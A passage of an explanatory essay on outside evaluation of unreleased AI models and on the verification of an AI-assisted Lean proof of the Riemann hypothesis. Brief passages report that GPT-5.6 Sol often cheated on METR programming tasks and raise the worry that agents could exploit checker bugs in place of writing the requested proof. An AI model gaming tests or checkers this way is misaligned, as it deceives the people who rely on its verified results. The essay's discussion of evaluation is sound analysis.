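Transluce says plainly that this is less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI had recently fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list.

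Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent if the company decides much of what the investigators see. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it cites are public. Those terms also include some useful protections. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it. Readers will therefore learn roughly what information is missing, but not what it would show.

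By early December, little had been published. Transluce's six-week project was only beginning, and Apollo Research's four-month project would run into 2027. The most substantial completed work by outsiders inside OpenAI was still the six-day Hugging Face investigation.

When a company announces an outside evaluation, it is easy to mistake access for evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's model has a serious hidden problem, and an independent evaluator spends a month there and finds nothing. The company can truthfully report that result however much access she had. If she would have found the problem 90% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to 9%. If her access was so narrow that she would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%.

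The pilots' subject is a bigger limitation for the question of AGI. All four examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would catch them. None is designed to find out whether an unreleased model can do most of the work people do. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public won't see its results for that model. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

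### Who pays and who gets invited back

The data scientist Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators are independent enough for their access to matter. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through donors and people who move between the organisations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Much of the money comes from philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry that AI could destroy humanity.

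The complaint about selection applies here too, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are the most likely to found an organisation that tests for extreme power, and to get funding from donors who expect the same. This selection could affect which tests they choose and how they describe the results, but it can't do much to change a score on a fixed test with public rules. Bak-Coleman's evidence is about connections rather than wrong results, and METR has published plenty that the companies and the optimists would not have wanted, including its finding that AI slowed programmers down.

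Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticizes AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independence. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators. Both sides know that an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

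This last worry has some support from the evaluators themselves. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback hadn't led to the removal of anything else important to their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting the influence, and the report still contained plenty to embarrass OpenAI. But less candid evaluators may feel the same pressure without disclosing it.

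Goodfire's position as an outside evaluator is more awkward. thezvi thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, though he is glad somebody is doing it. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

A law requiring audits could weaken companies' leverage over evaluators, because a company couldn't respond to a bad report by refusing further audits. Illinois passed such a law in 2026. According to MINT Research, it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Developers will still choose and presumably pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, so some of the pressure on auditors will remain.

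The audits will also check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it. An auditor could find that a company had followed every rule whether its unreleased model was nowhere near AGI or had already reached it. If Turner is right that superintelligence could arrive between late 2027 and the spring of 2028, the first compulsory audits will only be starting at about that time.

### From a score to AGI

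An outside test can establish what a particular version of a model scored with specific software and a specific amount of computing power. People who disagree about AGI can still accept that Astra got 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness. Such results are very useful in a debate where many claims are too vague to check. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which evaluators test a model, and a claim about AGI covers nearly all settings.

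Low scores can be more decisive than high ones. If a definition of AGI requires a system to learn unfamiliar games as people do, then a model that can't learn them even with the best available software isn't AGI under that definition, however well it writes code. A model that can learn them has met only one requirement. When o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, François Chollet, who created the tests, wrote that passing it didn't amount to AGI and that he didn't think o3 was AGI.

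Whether AGI is near is even harder to test, because evaluators can only test models that already exist. They can test a series of models and extend the trend, as METR does, but they then need to argue that the trend will continue and that it leads to AGI, which they can't do from access to today's models alone.

Evaluators could still come much closer than they have to testing for AGI by OpenAI's definition. They could give an unreleased model the work of an accountant, a paralegal and an office manager for three months, with the same instructions and software a new employee would get, and ask experienced people in each job to grade the results without knowing who did the work. If the model failed at all three jobs, it would be hard to argue that the company already had AGI by that definition. If it succeeded, sceptics would have to explain which other jobs were different and why.

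## Published results from unpublished models

Outsiders can check some results without testing the model that produced them. Suppose a company announces that its secret model has found two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can multiply the published numbers, 83 and 97, and see that they're right. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take decades to find, but a reader can check it step by step, and it's equally valid whether it came from a professor or a private model.

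This makes the author's motives much less important. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge works for Anthropic and announced his proof a day after the company's shares began trading. The timing would be a good reason for suspicion if people had to take his word for the proof, but they don't, because he published all of it as computer code.

### What Lean checks

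Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, the statement of a theorem acts as a specification, and a proof is code that meets it. For example, one theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself. Someone proving the theorem therefore starts with two numbers, j + j and k + k, and has to find a number that gives their sum when added to itself. She gives j + k, then shows that (j + j) + (k + k) equals (j + k) + (j + k), using rules of addition that others have already proved. Lean rejects the proof if she gives the wrong number or skips the last step.

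Long proofs contain a huge number of steps like these. People and AI models can write them with automated shortcuts, but Lean translates the result into a very simple language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding its business.

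But Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author says it means. In 2025, a project claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with no gaps and no new axioms, and it contained a theorem named "RH". In a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a reader pointed out that this theorem was trivial and didn't apply to the zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about. The theorem required a symmetry between a function's values at s and at 1 − s. The zeta function is 0 at −2 and about 1.2 at 3, so it lacks that symmetry.

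People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original hypothesis. Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The original hypothesis doesn't cover these points either, because mathematicians already knew about the zeros at the negative even numbers and the function has no finite value at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not word it to suit his proof.

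People must also check that the author hasn't assumed the hard part of the proof. Lean lets authors add axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing step. But it can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, and either would appear in that list.

### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement correct? Does the code compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

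The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and had results a day after the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules, or files, compiled. The code's five main theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its counterpart for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every module, and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the five rely on.

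Sutherland (2026) reports matching results from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also posted the proof as a single file so other people could check it without compiling the code. One of the checking programs needed about 50 GB of memory and took under four minutes on a large machine. Most people would have to rent a computer like that, but they wouldn't need Anthropic's permission or access to Claude.

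Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is less of a concern because the verdicts came from the checkers and other people repeated the work. Rubinstein published his scripts, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

A bug in Lean itself would be a more serious problem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unprompted, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough on METR's programming tasks that the worry is reasonable.

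The usual protection is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* admits that having one computer check another's work sounds circular, but explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, also comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

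On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the proof satisfies all four of Buzzard's criteria. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reported the next morning that Lean's own kernels were still checking that file. The official kernel had certainly accepted each module individually, so the disagreement is about the extra check of the exported file.

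This soon stopped mattering much. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein tested it with six kernels, including two of Lean's own, and all six had accepted it by the next day.

### Verified but not yet understood

Alpöge's original code used 17 million lines for one argument, which Sernau showed needed less than 1% of them. By comparison, Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, needed about 16 million lines to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge conceding that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also said he had been joking when he mentioned a 250,000-page written version.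 Several news reports had repeated that figure, although nobody could have checked it because he never released the document.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the argument, locates nearly all the difficulty in one estimate. Mathematicians have long known that a zero of the zeta function with a real part above 1/2 would make certain sums over the primes up to x grow faster than the square root of x. The proof shows that, over suitable ranges, these sums stay below x to the power 1/2 + 9ε, where ε can be as small as you like, which rules out any such zero. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, the zeros are symmetric about real part 1/2, so none of them can have a real part below 1/2 either.

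The hard part is proving that bound, and people are still trying to write a proof that others can follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two very long attempts, one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Rubinstein and Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives shorter accounts.

| Account | Pages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 6 | Proof of an essential arithmetic bound |
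| Rubinstein, second draft | 265 | Proof of thirteen hypotheses |
| Naskręcki | 1,155 | Full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 | Full independent review by people |

Holtz states in her abstract that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound, although MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents her six-page paper as the long-awaited piece that finally made the discovery accessible. In early December, therefore, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the theorem but a much weaker understanding of why it was true.

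Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. These rules date from when people had to find errors by reading, so the listing is little evidence against the proof.

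An extension of the proof shows why the list of axioms matters. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had applied the method to a wider class of functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which are supposed to be theorems from the existing literature. Somebody still has to confirm that they match those theorems exactly, because the computer would accept the proof even if an axiom were slightly stronger than the published theorem.

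### Which Claude was it?

It's uncertain whether this proof came from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's announcement, the primary source, didn't specify the version of Claude. MeteoWeb says it was an internal version, which is plausible because in August Anthropic had credited an unreleased research version with a result about the zeta function's zeros.

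The answer determines whether other number theorists can already try the same model on other problems, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had made a claim of similar size in September, when it said it had used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids flow always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. The Clay Institute offers another $1 million to anyone who can settle it. OpenAI supported its claim with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean.

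Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. But the magazine adds that mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question, which no kernel can resolve. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line once the zeta function is available, whereas the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem gives four alternative versions, with conditions on the fluid's starting state and on the forces acting on it. Someone who translates this into Lean therefore has many more chances to prove a slightly different theorem by mistake.

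In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model (Mehta counts 719). Many come with Lean proofs but others don't, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the unformalised ones could contain errors. Experts can read those without access to the model, which in principle answers the complaint about secrecy, but checking them takes specialists' time. If 300 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist two weeks to check, one person would need more than eleven years.

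### When people do the marking

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's own graders marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's solutions and required them to agree on the marks.

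The minimum for a gold medal that year was 35 points, so one lost point would have turned either result into silver. That's a good reason to prefer the official graders. But OpenAI published its model's solutions, so anyone who thought its graders had been generous could mark them again. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that a correct proof was correct, but that the organisers couldn't validate how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether the result could be reproduced.

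A few months later, outsiders corrected an OpenAI claim within days. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that tracks the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

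Finding those papers was useful, since some were so obscure that the person who keeps the list had missed them. But checking the solutions in Lean would not have exposed Weil's mistake. Even if every solution was correct, his claim was false, because the solutions weren't new and GPT-5 hadn't discovered them. Only someone who knew the literature, or was willing to search it, could spot the problem.

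### What a correct proof leaves hidden

The code doesn't show how much of the work Alpöge did and how much Claude did, which is its most important omission for the question of AGI. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis for anyone who asks is much closer to AGI than one that can do it only with a brilliant number theorist's help.

Alpöge had far more expertise than an ordinary user. He studied under a Fields medallist at Princeton, held a junior fellowship at Harvard, and had planned since his student days to work on this problem. He says that he steered the work towards the right setting, a new version of an argument that proves a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. He credits Claude with the technical mastery, including a startling suggestion about how long a chain of constructions called theta lifts needed to be. This division of labour is fairly specific, and his only obvious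 reason to play down his own part is that he works for the company that sells Claude. But the account is his recollection, and Claude compiled the timeline of the work that he published.

A sceptic who thinks that language models only recombine existing ideas can still credit Alpöge with the new idea. That would be much harder to argue if Claude had worked alone. Older human work also deserves part of the credit in such cases. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, and follows a strategy closely related to one that three mathematicians had already suggested.

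Anthropic disclosed more about its August result. The paper names Claude as the author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while a staff member, Jarred Sumner, "posed the problem and guided the investigation". The word "guided" could cover anything from encouragement to a decisive hint. But Anthropic also released a record of part of the run, which gives some idea of how much guidance there was, though it leaves out the model's private reasoning.

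The August run also shows failures that a finished proof would leave out. Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and couldn't. The result about zeros was a by-product. A list of Claude's lines of attack marks many as dead ends, including one described as a "theta tower", with the verdict "no escape". Chains of theta lifts were later central to the November proof, but the label "theta tower" is too short to show whether the two ideas are closely related.

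Failed attempts don't make a proof any less true, which is an advantage over most published science. A drug that works in one trial out of twenty, for example, may well have worked by luck. But failures do matter for judging the model. Readers can't work out the success rate of OpenAI's model from its 722 manuscripts alone, because it would be 72% if the model tried 1,000 problems and less than 1% if it tried 100,000.

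Readers also can't tell from the code how much the result cost. If it took six weeks of one mathematician's time and $10,000 of computing, universities could soon afford to attack most of their open problems this way. If it cost $50 million, only a few companies could afford to do this, and only for famous problems.

Repeating the discovery is harder than checking the proof, even with the same model. The proof is now public, so a model that produces it again may only have found it online or learned it in training. To measure the model's ability, outsiders would need access to it so they could give it new problems and count how many it solves. The complaint about secrecy therefore still applies to claims about how capable the model is, though not to whether the theorem is true.

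Finally, mathematics may be unusually easy for a machine to make progress in, because Lean can check proofs automatically. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify it. If a law firm asked the same model for 500 strategies and 1% were good, a skilled lawyer would have to read all 500 to find the five or so good ones.

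This doesn't mean Claude found its proof by blind repetition, and Alpöge's account doesn't suggest it did. But it weakens Wang's argument that a machine able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis has enough raw intelligence for nearly any other field. Most of the work in OpenAI's definition of AGI has no kernel to check it. Even in programming, where automatic tests are the closest equivalent, METR found that code that passed them often wasn't good enough to use.
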